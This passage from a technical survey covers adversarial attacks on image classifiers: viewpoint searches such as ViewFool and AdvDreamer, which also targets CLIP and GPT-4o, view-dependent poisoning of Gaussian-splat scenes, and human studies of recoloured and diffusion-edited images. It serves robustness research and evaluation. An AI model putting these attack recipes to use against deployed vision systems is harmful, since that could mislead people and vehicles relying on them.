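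An exact gradient would have to pass back through the renderer for every pixel at once, which takes more than 300 gigabytes of memory for a 400 × 400 picture. Dong and colleagues estimate it by sampling instead. In each of 100 rounds, they draw 50 camera positions, render them, record the victim's loss and move the centre of the bell curve in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L\,\sigma\epsilon-2\lambda\tanh(\mu+\sigma\epsilon)\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

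The first term moves the centre towards draws with a high loss. The second comes from the entropy and moves the centre back towards the middle of the range, where the distribution has the most room to spread. A similar rule adjusts the width σ. The attacker needs only the victim's output probabilities and makes 5,000 queries per object. That is far more than the diffusion attack's 720, but a single search yields as many different bad views as the attacker wants.

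### From the rendering to a real camera

An attacker will not place a real camera exactly at the position the search found, and the photograph will not look exactly like the rendering. A search for one worst view may settle on a position where the classifier fails because of a rendering flaw, such as a blur or stray speck, that the photograph will not contain. Rendering errors vary from view to view, so they are unlikely to mislead the classifier across a whole region. If most views in a broad region fail, the cause is probably the object's appearance from that side.

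Dong and colleagues tested this on computer models of 100 objects, which let them compare the NeRF rendering with a true picture from the same position. They attacked ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

| Victim and search | Errors across the distribution | Errors at its central view, NeRF rendering | Errors at the same view, true picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random views | 54.0% | | |
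| ResNet-50, no entropy term | 92.0% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50, λ = 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| Transformer, random views | 47.5% | | |
| Transformer, no entropy term | 85.0% | 91% | 77% |
| Transformer, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 92% | 88% |

These rates count every error, and both classifiers already mislabelled about 20% of the natural views. The entropy term lowers the success rate across the distribution by about three points, because a broader region contains some views that do not work. It also reduces how much the success rate drops in the true pictures, from 14 points to 4 for the transformer and from 9 to 7 for ResNet-50. Each point is one object and Dong and colleagues ran the experiment once, so the ResNet-50 difference could be chance, but the transformer's is less likely to be. The term also broadened the distribution as intended, raising the standard deviation of the angle around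 the object from 4.6° to 21.6° against ResNet-50.

For a physical test, Dong and colleagues photographed eight objects with a phone, built a field for each, ran the search and then filmed each object from around the position the search found. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven of them, labeling a school bus as a harmonica and a pineapple as a plate. The attack never worked on the eighth object, an orange. An orange looks much the same from every angle, and Alcorn and colleagues had also found that classifiers do far better on ball-like objects. The average error rate across all eight objects was 84%. Random views had fooled ResNet-50 54% of the time in the computer test, so some of the errors may have occurred without the search. The attack also worked on four objects photographed in their normal surroundings, including a street sign and a traffic light.

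The method is slow. On one graphics card, each object took about 6.5 hours to reconstruct and 4.5 hours to search, and all the experiments together took about 500 days of computing on a single card.

### ImageNet-V

Dong and colleagues published a fixed test set, ImageNet-V, so that others would not have to repeat the search for every classifier. It contains 100 pictures of each of the 100 computer models on a white background, with camera positions drawn from the distributions that fooled ResNet-50. Of the 40 classifiers they tested, most scored 70% to 80% on pictures from natural angles, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best were two transformers: a very large one that had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures (49.85%) and the large version of Swin (47.40%). Bigger networks tended to do better than smaller ones in the same family.

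The 40 classifiers included three ResNet-50s adversarially trained against pixel changes, with limits of 1, 3 and 5. These must be L2 distances, since an L∞ limit of 1 would permit every picture. None of the three did well, and neither did networks trained on artificially distorted pictures, although that training helps against blur and noise.

When Dong and colleagues took views found by attacking ResNet-50 and tested nine other classifiers on them, error rates ranged from 59.6% to 90.4%. ImageNet-V probably understates what an attacker could do to most of these networks, because the search for its views targeted only ResNet-50.

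### Training on bad viewpoints

ViewFool takes 4.5 hours per object, which is far too slow for adversarial training. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) made such training practical with VIAT, introduced in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. VIAT uses the usual min-max form, with ViewFool's objective as the inner problem.

A single bell curve covers only one region of bad views, but an object usually has several. A chair may confuse a classifier both from directly above and from behind. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced the bell curve with a weighted mixture of $K$ of them:

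$$p(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\,\mathcal{N}(u\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2 I).$$

The weights $\omega_k$ add up to 1, and the search adjusts them along with the centres and widths. If an object has few bad regions, some of the curves overlap or fade away. Using five curves instead of one made the distribution much broader but barely changed the error rate it caused in ResNet-50 (91.6% against 92.1%).

This attack, GMVFool, takes about 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool on the same hardware. Much of the gain presumably comes from a faster kind of radiance field, not from the mixture. To save more time, training updates the distribution for only one object per class in each pass after the first round. It also sometimes reuses the distribution of another object in the same class, because the network turned out to misclassify different sofas, for instance, from similar angles.

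Ruan and colleagues assembled IM3D, a set of 1,000 3D models in 100 ImageNet classes, because no existing collection had enough objects seen from all around. They used nine of the ten objects in each class for training and the tenth for testing. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and under GMVFool.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, attacked | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, attacked |
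|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus renderings from common angles | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus renderings from random angles | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT with one bell curve | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| VIAT with a mixture of 15 | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Unlike training against pixel changes, VIAT barely reduces accuracy on clean photographs. The fair comparison is with training on random angles, since any extra views of the objects help. Searching for bad views adds 26 points over random angles for ResNet-50 and 16 for the transformer. The mixture adds only about one point in this test, although it added 4.7 points for ResNet-50 when the attacker used ViewFool.

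The improvement is much smaller on real photographs. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 76.7% on shoes filmed in everyday settings, from 38.8% to 39.8% on chairs and from 81.4% to 86.9% on cameras. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at odd angles, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. These pictures are not the result of an attack, so there were fewer errors to correct, but accuracy on chairs and ObjectNet was low to begin with. The network seems to have learned more about how computer models of objects look from strange angles than about how real objects do.

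Ruan and colleagues also built a larger test set, ImageNet-V+, with about 100,000 pictures of the IM3D objects from angles that fool the transformer. The best of 40 conventionally trained classifiers scored 29.4% on it. VIAT raised the transformer's score from 11.8% to 75.5% and ResNet-50's from 15.7% to 31.3%. But 900 of the 1,000 objects in ImageNet-V+ were also in VIAT's training set, so the table is a better guide to performance on new objects.

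### A certified range of camera positions

An extended version of the work, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, adds a guarantee called ViewRS. It applies randomized smoothing to the camera instead of the pixels. The smoothed classifier averages the network's answers over many nearby views:

$$\hat g(v)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(R(v+\epsilon))\big].$$

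If the winning label has probability $p_A$, that label provably stays the same for every camera change of L2 length up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Each parameter is measured as a fraction of half its permitted range, so a radius of 0.1 covers a move of 18° around the object, 7° in height, or 3° of tilt, if nothing else changes.

With σ = 0.1 and a natural starting view, VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150, or from about 19° to 27° around the object. The share of objects with a certified correct label rose from 41% to 77%. For the transformer, the radius grew from 0.167 to 0.201 and the share from 78% to 94%.

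These radii are close to the largest the test could have certified. Ruan and colleagues took 1,000 samples per object and allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Even if all 1,000 samples agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only about 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.246. That radius spans at most 44° around the object or 17° in height, so the guarantee cannot cover the views from overhead and underneath that ViewFool often finds.

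ViewRS also guarantees the label only for renderings of a field that someone has already built. A car's camera supplies one picture of an unfamiliar object, and the classifier cannot compute a thousand neighbouring views from it. The method is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for protecting one in use.

### Models that connect pictures and language

CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, and similar vision-language models classify sketches, paintings and many other unusual pictures well, but are less accurate on objects seen from unusual angles. In the extended paper, the accuracy of CLIP's largest network fell from 82.0% on ImageNet photographs to 48.5% on ImageNet-V+, and that of its smallest fell from 65.1% to 2.5%. BLIP-2, a newer and larger model, had an accuracy of 57.9% on ImageNet-V+.

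Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, attacked such models from a single photograph. Their program cuts out the object, fills the hole in the background, and guesses the object's three-dimensional shape from the one view. It then turns, shifts and resizes the object and uses a diffusion model to blend it back into the scene with suitable shadows. As in ViewFool, the search looks for a distribution over six parameters by trial and error. It raises

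$$-\log p(y\mid x'),\qquad p(y\mid x')=\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ measures how well the new picture $x'$ matches the caption "a photo of a" followed by label $j$. This needs only the model's picture and text encoders, so the same pictures can then test models that describe images or answer questions about them.

Recognition was 65% to 80% worse for BLIP-2 and an open version of CLIP. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, did almost 50% worse at describing pictures and answering questions. *AdvDreamer* has to generate the sides of the object that the photograph does not show, so some errors may come from inaccuracies in those sides. However, the team reproduced some of the failures with real objects.

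VIAT needs a lot of computation for models of this size. Ruan, Dong and colleagues report in *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) that it takes around 400 hours on a graphics card for ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects. Their alternative skips the search through camera positions. They collected 4.6 million captioned pictures of almost 100,000 objects from many sides, and trained small parts added to CLIP to produce similar internal features for all views of the same object. Each training step concentrates on the views whose features lie farthest from the rest. Accuracy rose by 8.9 to 10.2 percentage points on viewpoint tests, depending on the size of the network, and fell by 0.2 to 2.6 points on other kinds of unusual picture. The gain is moderate for so much data, which fits an earlier warning in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) that adding training pictures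 is not an easy fix.

### Planting an appearance that depends on the view

*ComplicitSplat*, by Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), also depends on the camera's position, but here the attacker changes the object. The target is a scene stored as Gaussian splats, a faster successor to radiance fields. Such a scene consists of many soft, coloured blobs, each of which can change colour with the viewing direction, normally to reproduce reflections. A blob's colour is a weighted sum of nine fixed, smooth functions of direction, and the file stores nine coefficients for each of red, green and blue.

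People download such scenes to train and test robots and self-driving cars. The attacker takes a published scene, renders it from a chosen range of angles, and has an image generator repaint the object in those pictures. They then adjust the scene's parameters θ to minimise

$$\alpha\sum_{c\in C_{\text{adv}}}L\big(I_\theta(c),\tilde x_c\big)+\beta\sum_{c\in C_{\text{ben}}}L\big(I_\theta(c),I_0(c)\big).$$

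The first sum makes the rendering $I_\theta(c)$ match the repainted picture $\tilde x_c$ from the chosen angles. The second keeps it close to the original $I_0(c)$ from all other angles. Without the second sum, the new paint would also show from neighbouring angles, because nine smooth functions cannot change colour abruptly. When Hull and colleagues left it out, the attack remained as strong from the chosen angles, but the object looked clearly altered from the others.

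In Hull and colleagues' main example, a car looks normal from the ground but like tarmac from above, and several object detectors miss it from that angle. The attacker needs no access to those detectors. They report that the attack kept 97.5% and 93.9% of its effect against two recent defences for splat scenes. They had to rebuild both defences because neither had public code. The attack is purely digital, and they leave its transfer to printed, physical objects to later work.

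Many of these pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the detector correctly reports what they show. If the car looks like tarmac from above, a person would also see tarmac. The same is true of a lemon that vanishes or a stop sign that becomes a speed limit sign. The attack deceives whoever trusts the scene file, so comparing the file with the original would be more useful than making the detector more robust.

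### Can people name the object from there?

In viewpoint attacks on real objects, the label is certainly correct, but people may not be able to recognize the object from the chosen angle. A hammer seen end-on shows little more than a small patch of metal, so a classifier that gets it wrong may be making a mistake a person would also make.

Most of the studies assume that people can still recognise the object from the chosen camera position. Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range to keep objects recognisable and judged the resulting pictures natural and easy to recognise, but did not test this on people. Ruan and colleagues used the same ranges for VIAT. *AdvDreamer* adds a learned score for naturalness, trained on 120,000 pictures that GPT-4o rated and volunteers corrected. The score measures how realistic and physically plausible a picture looks, which helps to rule out distorted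 shapes, but a realistic picture can still show a chair from an angle at which nobody would recognise it.

Ollikka and colleagues tested people as well as models. They rendered 51 kinds of object upright and in random rotations, and 24 observers chose between the correct label and a plausible wrong one taken from a strong network's predictions. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects. Five leading image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects but 67.1% on rotated ones. Among vision-language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%.

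Almost half of the rotated pictures were chosen because the strong network had misclassified them, which might have biased the comparison against other networks. On the remaining pictures, people were still nearly perfect and the five classifiers averaged 80.0%. On the pictures the strong network had misclassified, the classifiers' average dropped to 54.2%, while people did no worse. The angles that confuse networks therefore don't generally confuse people.

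That result depends on how long people look. With unlimited time, they took about two seconds on average. When the picture disappeared after 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects was 88.4%, and after 40 milliseconds it was 69.8%, about the same as the classifiers'. They still made different mistakes from the classifiers, often when the object's long axis pointed towards the viewer.

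People would probably do somewhat worse in the attackers' tests than they did in this study. A person who sees a puzzling shape and the words "stretcher" and "matchstick" can work out which fits, whereas an ImageNet classifier normally has to pick from 1,000 labels. The study also used random poses, whereas ViewFool searches for the worst angle within its range, which may well be harder for people too. Ollikka and colleagues had also left out objects such as pens, which have no clear upright position.

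Dong and colleagues' experiments suggest indirectly that most of ViewFool's success does not require angles from which people would struggle to recognise the object. They repeated the search against ResNet-50 with much tighter limits of 45° to either side, 7.5° of tilt and 17.5° above or below level. People should recognise most objects from there, although flat ones such as a keyboard could appear edge-on. The central view still fooled the network for 79% of the objects, compared with 96% over the full range. In another test, they fixed the camera at a level front view and allowed only tilting, shifting and zooming, and the figure was 85%.

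## Testing whether people notice the changes

A photograph taken from an odd angle has not been edited, so there is no change to notice. Recolouring and latent-space attacks do edit the picture, and the papers that propose them usually describe the results as natural or imperceptible. SCOOTER, whose definition of an unrestricted attack requires that people not notice the change, tests these claims on human raters. In the study, Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate pictures from six attacks alongside real photographs, and none of the attacks met this requirement.

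### How SCOOTER works

The victim model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench. Fazlija and colleagues chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly with high confidence. Each showed a single kind of object and had no watermark, filter or other visible editing. They ran every attack on all 2,966 photographs and showed raters only the altered versions that fooled the model.

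The raters came from Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and each attack had its own group of 50 to 74 people. They first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues had edited these practice pictures by hand so that they would not favour any attack. The screening selects people who are good at spotting edits, but this seems to have little effect on the ratings. When the team included seven people who got only four pairs right, one attack's average rating moved from −1.67 to −1.65.

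Each person then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time in random order, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more pictures served as attention checks. Three were badly distorted, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The team excluded anyone who failed two of the six. Of the 128 people invited to the first study, 74 remained after all the checks.

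The participants expected edits. The study's title on Prolific was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", a leaderboard rewarded correct answers, and the instructions listed unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges as signs of editing. They spent an average of six to eight seconds on each picture. This makes the test stricter than everyday viewing. It may be strictest for colour attacks, because the participants had just practised on badly recoloured pictures.

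### The three colour attacks

SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, comes from *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) by Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran. (Another attack of the same name edits features of faces.) It describes each pixel by its hue $h$, which is a position on the colour wheel, its saturation $s$, which is how vivid the colour is, and its brightness $v$. It then shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amounts:

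$$h'=(h+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad s'=s+\delta_S,\qquad v'=v.$$

Green has a hue of about 0.33, so a shift of 0.5 turns it into magenta, at 0.83. Shapes and shading stay the same because the brightness does not change. In SCOOTER, the attack could try up to 1,000 random shifts per picture.

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, introduced cAdv, which uses a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network $C$ receives the picture's brightness $x_L$, a few colour hints $k$ and a mask $M$ that says where the hints belong, and it paints the rest. The attacker leaves the network and the brightness alone and searches for hints and positions that make the victim $f$ return a wrong label:

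$$\min_{M,\,k}\ L\big(f(C(x_L,k,M)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big).$$

To keep the colours believable, the search starts from 50 hints copied from the areas of the original photograph where the network's colour predictions are most certain. A road should therefore stay grey, while an umbrella, which could be almost any colour, can change.

Natural Color Fool (NCF), by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, takes its colours from real scenes. A second network divides the picture into regions such as sky, grass and car. For each region, the attack draws a realistic set of colours from a library with 20 sets for every kind of region. It merges these sets, weighted by area, into one target distribution with mean $\mu_H$ and covariance $\Sigma_H$, and recolours each pixel $x$ by

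$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top}=\Sigma_H.$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the mean and covariance of the original colours, and the 3 × 3 matrix $T$ gives those colours the spread of the target. The attack tries 50 targets, keeps the one that does the most damage, and uses the gradient to adjust each entry of $T$ by up to 0.2. It repeats this ten times and keeps the best result.

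NCF's library distinguishes grass from skin, but the attack then recolours the whole picture with a single matrix, so a colour that suits the grass may also tint the skin. The attack also keeps the most damaging recolouring it finds rather than the mildest one that works. These two choices may explain why Fazlija and colleagues saw strong tints across entire NCF pictures. Recolouring by cAdv mostly appeared as distinct patches, and by SemanticAdv as a subtler greyish cast.

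### The three diffusion attacks

DiffAttack and ACA search the latent space of Stable Diffusion. The third diffusion attack, AdvPP, is by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*. It draws a picture at random from a distribution that favours pictures with two properties:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_{\text{target}})\;p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_{\text{original}}).$$

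The factor $p_{\text{vic}}$ grows as the victim classifier's loss for the target label falls. A generative model supplies $p_{\text{dis}}$, which is high for plausible variations of the original photograph. In SCOOTER, this is a diffusion model fine-tuned for that photograph. If one candidate has $p_{\text{vic}} = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{dis}} = 0.1$, and another has 0.5 for both, the products are 0.09 and 0.25. The attack is therefore more likely to draw the second candidate, even though the first fools the victim more thoroughly.

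### Testing for equivalence

If nobody notices an attack, the altered images should get nearly the same ratings as real photographs, but an ordinary significance test cannot show that they do. It tests whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero, and a small or noisy study rarely produces surprising data, whatever the true difference is. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes a comparison of heart rates in two small groups with a p-value of 0.28. Many papers would report this as "no difference", although the data are inconclusive. Halsey (2025), writing about biology in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, likewise argues that a conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour.

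An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is too large to ignore and checks whether the data rule this out. SCOOTER uses the standard method, two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out for psychologists. Let $\hat d$ be the average rating of real photographs minus that of attacked ones, SE its standard error (how much $\hat d$ would typically vary if one repeated the study), and Δ the largest difference that counts as negligible, here 0.2. Then

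$$t_L=\frac{\hat d+\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad t_U=\frac{\hat d-\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

A large positive $t_L$ rules out a true difference of −0.2 or less, and a large negative $t_U$ rules out one of 0.2 or more. The attack passes only if the data rule out both. With a large sample, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, $\hat d\pm1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$, to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

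Suppose two studies each find a difference of 0.05. In the larger study, SE is 0.05 and the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, so the attack passes. In the smaller one, SE is 0.20 and the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.38, so the attack fails, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either study.

SCOOTER had enough data for a good attack to pass. By Lakens's formula, a truly unnoticeable attack would need about 650 independent ratings of each kind to have an 80% chance of passing, given how much these ratings vary. Each study collected at least 2,500 of each kind. The ratings are not fully independent, because some people are more suspicious than others and some photographs look odder, so Fazlija and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for both.

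The margin of 0.2 is less well founded. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants from the colour-attack studies and recorded each group's average rating of real photographs. The widest range of these averages was 0.75 to 1.11, and they chose ±0.2 to cover such fluctuations. The margin reflects how much averages vary by chance, not how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a better model from medicine, a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, which is the point at which patients with lower back pain report feeling slightly better. The equivalent here might be the difference in ratings at which a content moderator would start to reject pictures.

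### People noticed all six attacks

| Attack | Success against the victim | Attacked pictures | Real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Even AdvPP's difference is more than five times the margin, so a better margin would hardly have changed the verdict. Fazlija and colleagues base that verdict on failed equivalence tests, which do not by themselves prove that a difference exists. The conclusion is still safe, because the p-value for the upper bound rounds to 1.000 for every attack. A test in the opposite direction would therefore reject a difference of 0.2 or less with a p-value near zero.

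The difference between the ratings of real and attacked pictures is a better guide than the rating of the attacked pictures alone, because how people rate real photographs depends on what else they see. The real photographs in every study came from the same collection, but they scored much lower alongside AdvPP and ACA than alongside the other attacks. Those two studies also took people longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 for the rest. Subtle edits seem to make people suspect genuine photographs too. ACA's pictures were harder to tell from real ones than SemanticAdv's, even though they scored slightly lower.

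Fazlija and colleagues ran a seventh study on GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack related to the winner of a 2021 competition. The attack uses several surrogate models to build its images and stops at the smallest change that fools other surrogates. People noticed its changes about as often as those made by AdvPP, with a difference of 1.01, but it fooled the victim model on only 3.6% of the photographs.

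Their figures seem to show a trade-off between success against the classifier and imperceptibility, although they conclude that the two do not correlate. Ranking all seven attacks by success rate and by how much people noticed them gives a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Seven attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two least noticeable attacks were also the two least successful.

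### Different pictures and a hard victim

The trade-off may partly come from the choice of pictures. AdvPP fooled the victim on 241 photographs, probably those it was already closest to misclassifying, so a slight change was enough. NCF fooled it on about 2,735, including many that must have needed a larger change. A fairer comparison would use only the photographs on which every attack succeeded. Fazlija and colleagues have published the pictures and ratings, so other researchers could check this, although the shared set would be small.

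The robust target network also makes the attacks more noticeable than they would be against an ordinary network, since it withstands many faint changes. Earlier studies support this. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and showed online workers a cAdv picture beside its original for three seconds. At the setting that SCOOTER later used, workers picked the cAdv picture as the realistic one 47% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. In the small study by Shaar and colleagues, which also did not target a robust network, people took 57% of DiffAttack's pictures for originals. Both attacks did far better in these studies than in SCOOTER, though the procedures differ too much for a direct comparison, and SCOOTER's participants took much longer than three seconds.

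Fazlija and colleagues argue that their choice of victim network did not determine their findings. They tested the attacked pictures on four ordinary networks and found almost no relation between how many networks a picture fooled and how real it looked, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. But all the pictures came from attacks on the robust victim. The test shows that noticeable pictures do not transfer better, but it doesn't show how noticeable the changes would be if the same attacks were aimed at an ordinary network. To find out, researchers would have to run each attack on both kinds of network and have people rate the results together.

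SCOOTER also lacks a norm-bounded attack for comparison, so it cannot show that people notice unrestricted attacks more. Some norm-bounded changes are easy to see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that accept pictures, all with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 attacked pictures and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Everyone had to pick half of the pictures, so these figures show only how noticeable the attacks were relative to each other. Even so, attacks with the same pixel limit can differ greatly in visibility.

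### Automatic quality scores

Human studies are slow, and one SCOOTER study costs about £215, so most papers on unrestricted attacks rely on automatic scores. Yuan and colleagues assessed NCF's images with NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's technical and aesthetic quality. The images scored within 0.1 points of unaltered photographs on both measures. A high score means that a picture is sharp and pleasant, but a heavily tinted photograph can be both, so the score doesn't show whether people would notice the change.

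Fazlija and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their human ratings. One was the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID. A network turns every picture into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features for real ($r$) and attacked ($a$) pictures:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_a\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_a-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_a)^{1/2}\big).$$

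Fazlija and colleagues computed FID with features from DINOv2, a newer network than the usual Inception, so their values are not comparable with the FIDs in other papers. They also used TOPIQ, which compares each attacked picture with its original, and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to rate every picture on the scale the human raters used.

| Attack | Difference in human ratings | Pictures that fooled the victim (approx.) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Correlation of TOPIQ with ratings | GPT-4o correct |
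|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 241 | 1,865 | 0.10 | 29% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.14 | 61% |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 422 | 1,329 | 0.46 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 1,341 | 696 | 0.27 | 89% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 914 | 548 | −0.06 | 90% |
| NCF | 2.72 | 2,735 | 147 | 0.13 | 95% |

Ranking the attacks by Fréchet distance gave almost the reverse of the human ranking. NCF, which people noticed most, scored best, and AdvPP, which they noticed least, scored worst. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that the score does not match human perception.

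Much of the reversal probably arises because the attacks succeeded on different numbers of pictures. The Fréchet distance follows that number almost as closely as it reverses the human order. AdvPP's 241 successful pictures cover at most a quarter of the roughly 1,000 classes in the full collection and give a poor estimate of the covariance, so they would lie some way from that collection even if unaltered. NCF succeeded on nearly every photograph, so its set covers almost the same content as the full collection. Measuring the originals of AdvPP's 241 pictures would show how much of its distance comes from the attack. Either way, a low Fréchet distance is no evidence that people will miss an edit, and the distance is not a fair way to compare attacks with such different success rates.

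TOPIQ avoids this problem because it scores one picture at a time. It was the most consistent of the 15 such scores that Fazlija and colleagues tested, but its rank correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.3 for only one attack, SemanticAdv. Noise in the ratings explains some of the weak results. The rated NCF pictures averaged fewer than two ratings each, and nearly all the ratings were low, so there was little variation for the score to predict. The same explanation does not work for AdvPP, whose pictures had about ten ratings each but whose correlation was only 0.10.

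There is also reason to expect weak correlations, because TOPIQ and similar scores measure how far a picture is from its original, which the participants never saw. A large change, such as a recoloured wall, can look normal, while a small smear across a face looks wrong immediately.

### AI models as judges

GPT-4o was much cheaper than people, at about $5 for a full set of 2,966 pictures. It accepted 96% of the real photographs and flagged about 90% or more of the pictures from four of the attacks. However, it flagged only 29% of AdvPP's pictures and gave them an average rating of +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people. It rated real photographs at 1.81 on average, about twice as high as people did. GPT-4o tended to call a picture real unless the editing was obvious. When it flags an attack's pictures, that is useful evidence that people would notice the changes too, but people may also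 notice changes that it misses.

Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have published such a test on unrestricted adversarial examples. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of images. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly judged 78.8% of single images in a test on AI-generated faces. In a separate audit of the models' explanations, GPT-5.2 scored 93.8% and GPT-4o scored 58.3%. The question format also mattered. Gemini 2.5 did worse than chance when shown a real photograph next to the generated one, although this should have made the task easier.

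How well a model's judgements match people's also depends on the model. In *VETO* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from AI editing, five people judged whether 300 attempted edits had succeeded. Gemini agreed with the majority 87.0% of the time and Qwen, an open-weight model, 71.9%. Any two people agreed with each other 82.1% of the time on average. Judges who all favour one answer will often agree by chance. After correcting for this, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.60 and Qwen 0.37.

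### Whether the picture still shows the same class

SCOOTER asks people whether a picture looks modified, but not what it shows. It therefore tests only the last of the three conditions in its definition directly with people, and assumes that they would still give each picture its original label. This assumption is safe for most recoloured photographs, but less so for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's pictures as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. If people no longer see a lizard in a picture labelled "lizard", a classifier that gives it a different label may not be wrong.

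The label votes on Song and colleagues' generated digits tested which class people saw, but not whether they noticed an edit. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a more careful test of the class, in which participants see one picture at a time and choose one of ten labels or "Cannot tell". Without that last option, someone who recognised nothing would still be right a tenth of the time by guessing. Each participant also sees only one altered version of any picture, so they cannot recognise a badly damaged version from memory of another.

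### What an evaluation should report

The most useful single figure would be the share of all the original photographs attacked for which the attack fools the victim classifier, people still name the correct class, and people accept the result as unmodified. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 40% of photographs, people name the correct class for 90% of those, and they accept half of the correctly named pictures as unmodified. The figure is then 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 18%. AdvPP's figure could not exceed 8.1%, however natural its pictures looked. People should also judge real photographs, because they wrongly suspect some of those of being modified.

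Readers also need several details to interpret such a figure:

- The ratings should include unaltered photographs and a norm-bounded attack at a stated ε. For a latent-space attack, they should also include photographs that have passed through the encoder and decoder without an attack.
- The same people should rate all the attacks, on the same photographs. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) comes close: each participant rated 25 originals and 25 pictures from each of three attacks in one session, on the same monitor.
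- The report should say how long people looked and whether they knew to expect edits. People in Ollikka and colleagues' study did much worse on rotated objects that they saw only briefly, and viewing time may well matter for edits too.
- Researchers should fix the equivalence margin before collecting ratings and give a reason for it. They should also publish the confidence interval, so that readers who prefer another margin can apply their own.
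- If an AI model replaces some of the raters, people should check a sample of its answers for each attack separately, since GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 29% to 95% across the six.
- Judges should give reasons. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, collected a confidence rating and short reasons with each verdict, from people and AI models alike. Reasons can reveal whether a judge has found the edit or merely distrusts an old, badly lit photograph.

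## Why defences built on norms fail outside the ball, and what has been tried instead

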